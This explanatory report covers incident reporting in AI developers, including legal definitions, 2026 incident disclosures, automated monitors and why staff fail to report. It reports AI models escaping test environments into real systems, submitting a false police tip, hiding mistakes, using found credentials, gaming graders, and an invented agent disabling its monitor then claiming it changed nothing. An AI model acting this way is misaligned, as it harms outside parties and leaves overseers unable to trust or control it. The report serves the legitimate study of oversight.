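# Incident-reporting routines in AI research and development teams

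## What counts as an incident, a near miss and a reporting routine in an AI team?

Incident reporting is the practice of recording accidents, close calls and faults so that an organisation can learn from them. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have long relied on it, and companies that build AI systems have begun to adopt it. Their staff are often the first to notice a problem, such as something odd in a training log or a gap in a test environment that was meant to be isolated, and the company learns of it only if they tell someone.

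One way to get more people to report problems is to ask them. A reporting routine is a repeated, scripted practice of asking team members about incidents and near misses and recording their answers. The best-known version is the safety huddle, a brief, regular team meeting with a fixed agenda about recent and expected safety problems. It is still unclear whether such routines would lead people who build AI systems to report more of what they see. Nobody appears to have published a trial of one inside an AI company, so the evidence comes mostly from hospitals and industry. Applying that evidence to AI teams requires some care in defining the terms.

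### Incidents, near misses and model failures

An **incident** is an event in which an AI system, or the work of building it, caused harm or broke a safety limit. Suppose a team tests how well a model can hack on a network that should be isolated, but somebody has left an outside connection open and the model starts probing a real company's servers. That is an incident even if the model fails to break in, because it acted outside the limits the team had set.

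A **near miss** is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The same team's open connection would have been a near miss if a colleague had read the settings file an hour before the test and closed the connection.

A **model failure** is model behaviour that the developers did not intend and would want to know about, whether or not it causes harm. Developers often train a coding model by letting it attempt tasks while a program, the grader, scores each attempt. The model can learn to raise its score by editing the grader's tests instead of fixing the bug. Nobody is harmed, but the model has learned a behaviour its developers did not want, and its scores no longer measure how well it fixes bugs.

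These categories overlap, since a model failure can cause an incident, but a near miss can also happen before any model has done anything, as with the settings file. An incident, near miss or model failure is a reportable event only if the organisation's own rules call for a report. For example, a company might treat a single gamed training task as noise but require a report when there is a pattern of them.

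Wei and Heim (2026) define these terms differently in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They use "incident" for both harm events and near misses, and distinguish incidents from hazards, which are conditions of the system that could lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world. Under their definitions, the open connection that a colleague closed before the test looks more like a hazard than a near miss, because the model never ran. This difference matters if a team wants to compare its near-miss count with another team's, but not if it only wants to fix its settings.

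*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the question of whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. If a model games its grader in 4,000 training attempts, a team could defensibly record one incident or 4,000.

Near misses interest safety researchers because they should be more frequent than accidents and can have the same causes. Suppose the hacking test goes wrong only if somebody leaves the network open and the person who checks the settings then overlooks it. If the network is left open in one test out of ten, and the checker overlooks one open connection out of ten, then 1,000 tests produce about 100 open connections, of which the checker catches 90 and misses 10. The team has nine near misses for every incident, all caused by the same initial mistake, so it could find and fix the faulty settings template long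 before it had ten incidents to study.

The argument applies only where near misses and accidents have the same causes. The team would learn nothing from ninety reports of open connections about a model that misuses access its developers deliberately gave it. Still, industries with long experience of serious accidents routinely collect reports of near misses, and Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

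### What the law counts

Lawmakers have mostly drawn the line closer to actual harm than an AI team would for its own purposes.

The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A close call does not count, because one of these outcomes must have occurred. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition several incident-tracking projects use, also ties the word "incident" to harm that has occurred.

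The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) covers "high-risk" AI systems but not the separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies with those models can use a voluntary code, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. Companies that sign the code agree to consider near misses when they look for risks and when they review their safety frameworks, but the deadlines for incident reports apply only to serious incidents.

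California took a different route. Under the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs), or their alteration or theft, if death or injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
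- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or injury
- deception by a frontier model against its own developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, if nobody was running a test meant to bring out that behaviour and if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A frontier model here is a broadly capable model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars of damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

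The item on deception is the unusual one, since it requires no harm at all. The item on weights is stricter than one might expect: a spy who copied a model's weights and injured nobody would fall outside it. (The whistleblower part of the same law has a slightly wider version, in which damage to property or its loss is enough.)

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same four items as the main Californian definition. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

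An invented case shows why the choice of definition matters. An AI company uses its own frontier model as a coding agent, and a monitoring program reviews every command the agent runs. An engineer reading old logs discovers that the agent had changed the monitor's settings to skip certain commands, then written in its work summary that it had changed nothing. The engineer restores the settings, and the skipped commands turn out to have been harmless.

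| Definition | Does the event count? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | No | None of the listed harms occurred |
| EU Code of Practice, "near miss" | Perhaps | Whether a serious incident could have followed |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, "critical safety incident" | Perhaps | Whether the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Wei and Heim, "incident" | Probably | Whether real-world harm could have followed |
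| "Incident" in the sense of an event that caused harm or broke a safety limit | Yes | The agent switched off part of its monitoring |

Small changes in the facts can change which definitions apply. If the agent had done the same thing in a test built to tempt it, the Californian and New York definitions would no longer cover it, though the engineers would surely still want to record it as a model failure. If one of the skipped commands had wiped a customer's records, the European definition might apply because of the serious harm to property.

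A team that used the AI Act's definition for its internal rules would therefore not record this episode, and it would lose the warning. The legal definitions determine when a company must report something to a government. They are poorly suited to a team meeting, where it seems better to ask a broad question and let somebody with legal training sort the answers afterwards.

### Channels and routines

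A reporting channel, such as a web form, a hotline or a chat room for safety concerns, passively receives reports. An organisation can have many channels. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) maintains for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

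In a reporting routine, somebody asks the members of a team the same questions at set times and writes down their answers, including "nothing this week".

To use a channel, a person has to recognise that an event is worth reporting, remember that the channel exists, and interrupt other work to write to it. A routine sets aside time for reporting and helps people remember to do it. It also prompts them to say when they have nothing to report. If a chat room stays empty for a month, there may have been nothing to report, or people may have seen several events and posted none of them. "Nothing this week" is a more explicit answer, but it may be false, and a team that says it out of habit is no better off than one with an empty chat room.

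Samwald and colleagues warn that the information that could explain a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident. A weekly question is more likely to reach an engineer while the relevant log still exists.

Teams still need reporting channels, because some events can't wait for the next meeting and some people will report things in an anonymous form that they wouldn't say in front of their manager.

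### Telling the team, telling the state and blowing the whistle

Internal reports stay inside the organisation. An engineer reports to the team or a safety group, under rules the company writes. The aim is to learn, so the threshold for reporting can be low.

A company must report an event to a government only when the event meets a legal definition. Companies report to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York.

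A whistleblower believes that their employer is doing something dangerous or unlawful, and the law may protect them against retaliation. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's rules for frontier developers. They can report to the attorney general or to a manager, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal process. Whistleblowing can therefore happen entirely within a company, but it differs from telling colleagues that a test network had an open connection because it accuses the company of doing something dangerous or unlawful. Davis Polk notes that New York's act has no whistleblower protections.

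One practical reason to keep these processes apart is that people who expect a penalty have little incentive to volunteer what they know. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems meant for learning from those meant to hold companies accountable, and find that few systems manage both for this reason. American aviation addressed the problem by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a voluntary reporting system.

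An AI team can't completely separate its internal reporting from the reporting the law requires. New York gives a developer 72 hours to notify the state after it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The developer might well learn this from a remark in a team meeting.

### Psychological safety, safety culture and safety climate

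Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes and raise concerns without being punished or humiliated. It is more a trait of the team than of the company, so two teams in the same company can differ in it. In the hacking example, it affects whether the person who left the connection open says so.

Safety culture is a broader concept than psychological safety. It consists of the shared values and habits that show how an organisation weighs safety against its other goals. Beckel, Yetter and Worthington (2026), in *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions*, give a similar definition from the FAA, which emphasises commitment to safety over competing demands. They organise their review around ten traits from an International Atomic Energy Agency model. One trait, "raising concerns", means that staff feel free to bring up safety problems without fear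 of retaliation or harassment, so it overlaps considerably with psychological safety. The other nine include how leaders behave, how people make decisions and whether problems get fixed. In an AI company, for example, safety culture affects how people decide whether to delay a launch when a model fails a safety test a week beforehand.

Safety climate is what employees say in surveys about the priority of safety at their workplace. It is the easiest of the three to quantify, and a company can repeat the survey every year to track changes. But the answers reflect perceptions, and staff may sincerely report that safety comes first in a company that has never had to delay a product for it. Samwald and colleagues' signs of a healthy risk culture include both anonymous surveys in which staff feel comfortable raising concerns and internal reporting channels that people use. A company could easily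 have such surveys without having reporting channels that people use.

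## How do AI developers learn of their own failures now?

AI developers learn of many of their failures late, by searching old logs. Few of the accounts they published in 2026 describe an engineer who saw something go wrong and told a colleague. More often, someone searching months of records found an event that nobody had noticed at the time. In several cases, the company started looking only because of news from outside. Automated monitors have since become much faster. Staff reports are the hardest for outsiders to see. The law now requires some companies to have an internal reporting channel, and OpenAI has publicly described one, but no developer appears to have published how many reports its employees make.

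### Channels that the law requires

California's SB 53 has the most specific rules. They apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train frontier models and, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. These developers must run an internal process that lets whistleblowers anonymously report company activities they believe in good faith pose a substantial danger to the public or break the state's rules.

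The company must then send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report. The monthly update seems sensible, since someone who reports a problem and hears nothing has little reason to report the next one. It also means that a one-way suggestion box isn't enough, because the company must be able to reply to someone whose name it doesn't know.

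SB 53 gives the right to use this channel only to the safety staff covered by its whistleblower protections. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies. An engineer who maintains the test network and notices an open connection might not, and the staff of an outside firm that builds the tests almost certainly don't. A company can open its channel to everyone, but the law doesn't require it to.

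SB 53 also sets a high threshold for a report. A model that games its grader, or an error in a settings file that somebody corrected in time, would rarely amount to a substantial danger to the public. The law gives safety staff a valuable, protected way to report serious dangers, but a company that wants to hear about ordinary failures needs another channel as well.

The EU's voluntary code takes a softer approach. Its Measure 8.3 is the source of Samwald and colleagues' signs of a healthy risk culture. Besides staff who feel comfortable raising concerns, these include staff who know which channels to use, channels that are "actively used", and a company that acts on the reports. These are indicators, so a company with an empty channel hasn't automatically broken the code, and the code sets no number of reports that would count as active use. (Whether a busy channel is even a good sign is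 a harder question, because it could mean candid staff or a lot of failures.)

### What companies have published about internal reporting

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released on 16 September 2026, is the fullest public description of a company's own reporting process. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI uses "misalignment" for any behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, which is close to what this report means by a model failure. Any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it.

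Suppose an OpenAI engineer finds in a training log that a model has described tests it never ran, and flags the case. OpenAI aims to publish a report within six business days if little is left to investigate, or within 12 if the case needs some more technical work. If the model also turns out to have sent files to another company, the case moves to a slower track with no fixed timetable. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that an employee who thinks the company should disclose a case can take it to senior leadership if colleagues disagree.

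OpenAI also relaxed its requirements for publishing. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, it had planned to collect several cases and release them together, but now reports a case even when it hasn't fully fixed the behaviour. That should help staff too, since an engineer can flag something without having a solution.

The process is still a channel, because it depends on somebody using it. The deadlines govern how fast OpenAI publishes, but they can't shorten the time an engineer takes to notice something or decide to flag it. The definition also leaves a gap for near misses. If a colleague finds an open network connection and closes it before the test starts, no model has misbehaved, so it isn't obvious that the incident belongs in a system for reporting misalignment.

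Anthropic has published more about how it reviews failures than about how its employees report them. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) refers to a "blameless postmortem culture". A blameless postmortem is a written review of one failure that looks for causes in the system rather than a culprit. In this case, Anthropic meant that it would approach the fixes as if it were solely responsible, although an outside partner had also played a part. Readers learn little from this about what happens to an employee who admits to a mistake.

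Anthropic later revised part of that review. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had wrongly been told they had no internet access and seemed to believe their targets were simulated. By September, staff had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Anthropic then concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. The early account was partly wrong, but publishing it quickly seems to have been worth that risk. A team that asks its members for reports should probably accept the same risk and not expect them to diagnose what they saw.

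Anthropic conducted a broader review of reward hacking, in which a model games its grader. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses the review, and ITmedia's Japanese article *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* gives the details. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in a model called Claude Mythos Preview and threw away three days of training. In April, it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and checked them all. More than 10% of the environments in use had a problem, such as a broken task, a wrong setting or a grader that the model could game.

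To find out whether this mattered, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which reward hacking had occurred or seemed possible. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its test environment, attack internal systems and alter its own reward. It had not done this to a comparable degree before the extra training. An engineer who dismisses a gameable grader as noise may therefore be ignoring something that makes the model more dangerous elsewhere.

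The 10% figure is also rare evidence of how many faults a thorough search can find in a system that people use every day. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many of those faults an engineer had already noticed, which would be the most useful number for judging whether a reporting routine could help.

Very little is public about how developers handle near misses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published a brief on precursor events in May 2026, but no developer appears to have released a near-miss log, a count of near misses or an example of a near miss that led to a fix.

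### How the failures of 2026 came to light

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. It notified those organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

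The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Almost all of the delay in finding them came before anyone thought to look. Anthropic then found them in about a day, even though they involved only six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed.

Anthropic and its partner Irregular, which had built the test environments, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither realised that the connection was live. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either. Only PyPI, a public registry of Python software, reacted. Its automated security system removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude had uploaded it. PyPI presumably had no way of knowing that the package came from an AI company's test, so nobody who could have stopped the tests was alerted.

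This first search missed a fourth incident, from January. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to look through the transcripts, and the search left out a set that also turned out to involve internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is encouraging, although the people who designed the search already knew about those four.

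Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which models submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions on data. In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it filled in the tip form with an invented sighting and submitted it. The instructions had ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to rule out submitting forms.

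The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model sent it on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal, and that seems fair for a tip that nobody read. But Anthropic would have been just as unaware for those ten weeks if a detective had taken the tip seriously.

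OpenAI's first six reports under its new framework show similar gaps. Fried and Sabin describe models that hid mistakes, used login keys they had found online, or uploaded files to public websites without asking. In one case, a model couldn't find a source for its answer, so it put a file on the internet and tried to cite it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates this case to October 2025. Financial Express gives 25 May 2026 as the discovery date of what appears to be the same case, and OpenAI published it on 16 September. It therefore took about seven months to discover and almost four more to disclose. At least two other cases have the same discovery date, which may mean that somebody was reviewing a batch of old records and that nobody had flagged the cases individually.

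| Event | When it happened | How it came to light | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file in order to cite it | October 2025 | Discovery dated 25 May 2026 | About 7 months |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems | January 2026 | Staff were assembling records for METR | About 7 months |
| Three other Claude models break into real systems | April 2026 at the earliest | OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search | About 3 months for the earliest |
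| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false police tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic found it, apparently in a wider review | 72 days |
| OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | 20 September 2026 | An automated monitor raised an alert | Within 15 minutes |

The Indian Express reports that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened, so long delays aren't limited to two companies.

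Nobody can tell from these disclosures how often such incidents happen. OpenAI warned that its reports describe individual cases and don't show how frequent misalignment is, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state may be counting incidents that OpenAI would not, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether the right number is closer to six or to 80.

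### What automated monitors catch

The last row of the table looks very different from the others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains how the company has rebuilt its safeguards since the Hugging Face breach, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the monitoring. First, small programs called probes check a model's internal activity for telltale patterns. Other AI models then review its reasoning and tool use. If something still looks wrong, an AI agent reads the whole transcript and decides whether to call a person. OpenAI applies this monitoring to all reinforcement learning of its frontier models (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores), to their evaluations, and to its employees' use of its coding tool.

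On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited access to the internet. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's disclosure. In under 20 minutes, the alert had reached someone who could act on it, and no employee had to decide whether to report the incident.

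OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face breach through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models had left their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI built the system after the Hugging Face breach and partly in response to it. But it does show how much time there was in July to act on a warning.

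Anthropic has a similar system that blocks unexpected attempts to reach the internet, ends the test and alerts a person. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on records of its own incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor reads the model's written reasoning afterwards to look for reckless behaviour. It missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

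Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model talked about its shortcuts 61% less, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone watching only the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

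The Google case began when somebody set up a training run wrongly, which made the model's behaviour harder to see. Such an error would be hard to detect with a monitor that reads transcripts, but an engineer who compared the settings with the plan could find it in a few minutes. If the engineer found it before the run began, there would be no transcript, and the company would hear of the near miss only if the engineer mentioned it.

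People also report many ordinary service failures. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of incidents at a large provider of these services and found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. One likely reason is that a language model can fail without producing an error message. If an update makes its answers subtly worse, the service still responds quickly and in full sentences, so a person has to notice that the answers are bad.

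That 38.3% shouldn't be applied directly to safety incidents in research teams. It comes from one provider and covers problems such as outages and poor output, and the person who reports an outage may well be a customer. It also predates the monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic installed in 2026. But it is the best available number from inside the AI industry, and it suggests that a company relying only on monitors would have missed many problems, or at least learned of them later.

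### News from outside the company

Outsiders played a part in an unusual number of these discoveries. Anthropic had been testing its models' hacking abilities for well over a year when OpenAI's disclosure prompted its first search of past tests. Anthropic found the fourth incident during its preparations for METR. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

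Developers have started to give outsiders a more regular role, on very different terms. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers a wide range of transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, the company announced that staff from four organisations would work inside it as "embedded assessors".

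Several safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety programme falls well short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the programme's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation can continue. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

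Some of these limits are understandable in a company with secrets to protect. The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend if the aim is to learn of failures, because it removes employees' main reason for talking to an outsider, which is that their employer isn't present. Assessors who can see model checkpoints and training data but can't talk informally with the engineers will mostly find what is already recorded.

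### Would anyone have had something to report?

Nobody appears to have published a study of a reporting routine inside an AI developer, and no developer appears to have said publicly that it runs one. Some teams may well have something similar, since software engineers often hold short daily meetings and write postmortems. The direct evidence from AI companies is limited to descriptions of reporting channels, accounts of particular failures and some tests of monitors.

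A sceptic could reasonably argue from those accounts that money is better spent on monitors than on reporting routines, because monitors can read millions of transcripts without getting tired. A routine can only collect what people have noticed, and in most of the disclosed cases nobody seems to have noticed anything. If a team leader at Anthropic had asked every Monday in May whether anyone had seen a model reach the internet, everyone would truthfully have said no.

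The argument relies on disclosed cases, which are a skewed sample. Most came from searches of transcripts, which miss anything that wasn't recorded there. If an engineer once wondered aloud whether a test network was really closed, was told that it was, and dropped the subject, the remark would not show up among 481 million transcripts, though a weekly meeting might have caught it. We can't learn from the published record how often this happens.

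A routine could ask people to check things as well as remember them. Anthropic has said that careful checks of every internet connection before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A team could ask each week which test environments are supposed to be offline and who has confirmed that they are. If Anthropic and Irregular had each assumed that the other was responsible, the first honest answer would have been that nobody had confirmed it, and someone could have checked that day.

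## Why do people who notice a failure not report it?

Noticing a failure early doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a team inside OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May 2026. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued, and the models broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company has admitted that these signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

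Unlike in most of the failures that companies disclosed in 2026, somebody noticed at the time, but it made no difference for weeks.

### From an event to a useful report

Suppose an engineer is checking the results of a coding test that should run offline, and one transcript shows that the model downloaded a file from a public website. The engineer has to spot that line among thousands, recognise it as something the company wants to hear about and not just a quirk of the test, and decide to mention it. Somebody then has to write it down where others can find it, and a person with the authority to stop the test has to act.

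Some invented percentages show how the losses add up. Each one applies only to the events that passed the step before.

| Step | Share that passes | Events left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the event | 80% | 80 |
| They recognise it as reportable | 75% | 60 |
| They decide to speak | 75% | 45 |
| Somebody records it | 80% | 36 |
| Somebody acts on it | 75% | 27 |

The overall share is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.27. Each step loses at most a quarter of the events that reach it, but 73 out of 100 events lead to nothing. The reporting probability, the share of reportable events that somebody notices and reports, is 36%.

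Improving only one step has a limited effect. If 90% of people decided to speak up instead of 75%, the company would act on about 32 events instead of 27. If recognition and recording also rose to 90%, it would act on about 44.

Hospital incidents seem to go unreported at a similar rate. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) cites an American estimate that 50% to 96% of incidents go unreported. *Incident reporting systems* (Hewitt, Chreim and Forster, 2016) cites a study in which hospitals' reporting systems contained only 15% of the incidents that reviewers found in patients' charts. No AI developer appears to have published a comparable figure.

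### Deciding what counts

Archer and colleagues reviewed 110 studies of why health workers do or don't report incidents, with more than 29,000 participants in total. They counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. In 31 of these, staff were unsure what counted as an adverse event or near miss, and in another 36 they were unclear about reporting itself. Another 40 concerned the level of harm, since people were less likely to report an incident that had hurt nobody, and 18 concerned events so frequent that staff thought everyone already knew about them.

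Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 people who worked in general internal medicine at a teaching hospital in Ontario. The hospital asked staff to report any circumstance in which medical care caused harm or potential harm. That includes a doctor writing an order in the wrong patient's chart, but an educator said nurses would just phone the doctor to have it corrected and would file a report only if the error had consequences. The educator also said that staff did not agree on what a near miss was, despite the hospital's broad written definition of what to report.

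Unclear definitions are probably a bigger obstacle in AI research, though this is an inference and nobody appears to have measured it. Everyone on a hospital ward agrees that giving the wrong drug is an error. Models in training do unexpected things every day, and researchers often run experiments to find out what a model will do. Someone who sees a model game its grader could reasonably consider it a normal result of an unfinished training run.

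*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of deceptive AI behaviour that people had described on the social network X, warns that less technical people may not realise that such behaviour is noteworthy. Experts could have seen it so often that they no longer think it worth reporting. In Ontario, requests for X-rays and other scans got lost so regularly that doctors had stopped thinking of the losses as reportable, although they knew that patients waited longer as a result.

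One remedy is to ask for more reports. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers record any concerning autonomous behaviour they observe in their own use of a model, with a deliberately low threshold. The engineer with the odd download wouldn't need to decide whether it was misalignment. But Archer and colleagues warn that too many reports can make it impossible to investigate each one properly. A rule such as "report any internet connection from an offline test" would probably work better than "report anything concerning", because different engineers would apply it in the same way.

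### Fixing the problem and moving on

Some of the alcohol swabs at the Ontario hospital had dried out in their packets. Nurses would open five or six until they found a wet one, then get on with their work. Nobody could look for the cause until one of them asked why so many were dry.

Hewitt and Chreim found that most staff fixed problems themselves when they could and told nobody. One nurse described picking up the wrong intravenous fluid, noticing the mistake and putting it back. The nurse knew this officially called for an incident report, but said staff "would drown in paperwork" if they filed one every time. In another case, a patient received the wrong type of insulin. The team caught the mistake early and checked the patient's blood sugar, and a doctor in training thought this made a report unnecessary.

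These people saw fixing a problem for their own patient as good care, and filing a form would not have helped that patient, so they weren't necessarily hiding anything. The study covers a single department, whose leaders suggested many of the interviewees, so it is better evidence of how people reason than of how often they fix problems without reporting them.

Effort also matters more in Archer and colleagues' review than their main result suggests. They put fear of adverse consequences first, with 161 mentions, but they split effort between two categories. The time a report takes (29), the complexity of the process (28), workload (50) and poor access to the reporting system (27) total 134 mentions.

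An AI team may be especially prone to fixing and forgetting, because the engineer who finds a bug is often the person who fixes it. That engineer might close an open network connection by changing one line in a settings file. Engineers already leave better records than nurses do, though, because their software keeps the old settings, the new ones and a short note about the change. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, calls records such as bug reports "incident analogues", because they serve some of the same purposes as incident reports. But someone who reads the note "fix network settings" won't learn that the last dozen tests ran with the connection open.

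An approaching launch date further discourages reporting because people have less time to write things down and the report itself might delay the launch. By contrast, a nurse who reports the wrong bag of fluid doesn't put a shared project at risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research on groups that behave dishonestly when they share a reward, and suggests that releasing a model or raising the company's market value could be such a reward. Any estimate of how strongly this affects AI teams would be a guess.

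### Blame and rank

The 161 mentions of fear in Archer and colleagues' review include 30 of litigation, 24 of blame, 22 of other people's judgement and 10 of damage to a career. These counts don't prove that fear has the largest effect, because the reviewers counted an article more than once if it mentioned fear repeatedly, and researchers may have asked about fear more often than about other reasons. The reviewers also found 12 cases in which fear made no difference to reporting and 13 in which it made people more likely to report. Eight of those 13 concerned litigation, perhaps because it is harder to accuse a doctor of a cover-up once they have filed a report.

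People can also keep fearing punishment after it has stopped. Hewitt and colleagues interviewed 85 people at the Ontario hospital, including the original 40. Many nurses in general medicine believed that the reporting system no longer punished anyone, while doctors were more sceptical. One senior nurse remembered being "petrified" as a young nurse because of a rumour that three medication errors led to discipline, but didn't know whether the rule had ever existed.

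There is less evidence on rank. Pressure from seniors not to report accounts for only seven of the 748 mentions. Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care*, looked at 15 studies and found mixed results, with junior staff reporting more in one study and senior staff in another. Questionnaires may be a poor way to detect such pressure, since few people like to say they kept quiet because of their boss.

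Fear of blame may discourage reports of ordinary mistakes less in AI teams than in hospitals. A wrong setting has usually injured nobody, and many software teams already write blameless postmortems. But some reports criticise another person's decision. An engineer who thinks a safety test was too easy may have to tell the person who designed it, who may also influence the engineer's promotion. There is little reason to expect that conversation to be easier than it is in a hospital.

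Accusing an employer of wrongdoing is riskier than reporting a failure. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) covers cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Whistleblowing harmed the person's career prospects in 43% to 57% of these cases. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40% to 80%. Everyone in these cases eventually spoke up, so we can't use them to determine how many others stayed silent.

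### The dismissals at OpenAI

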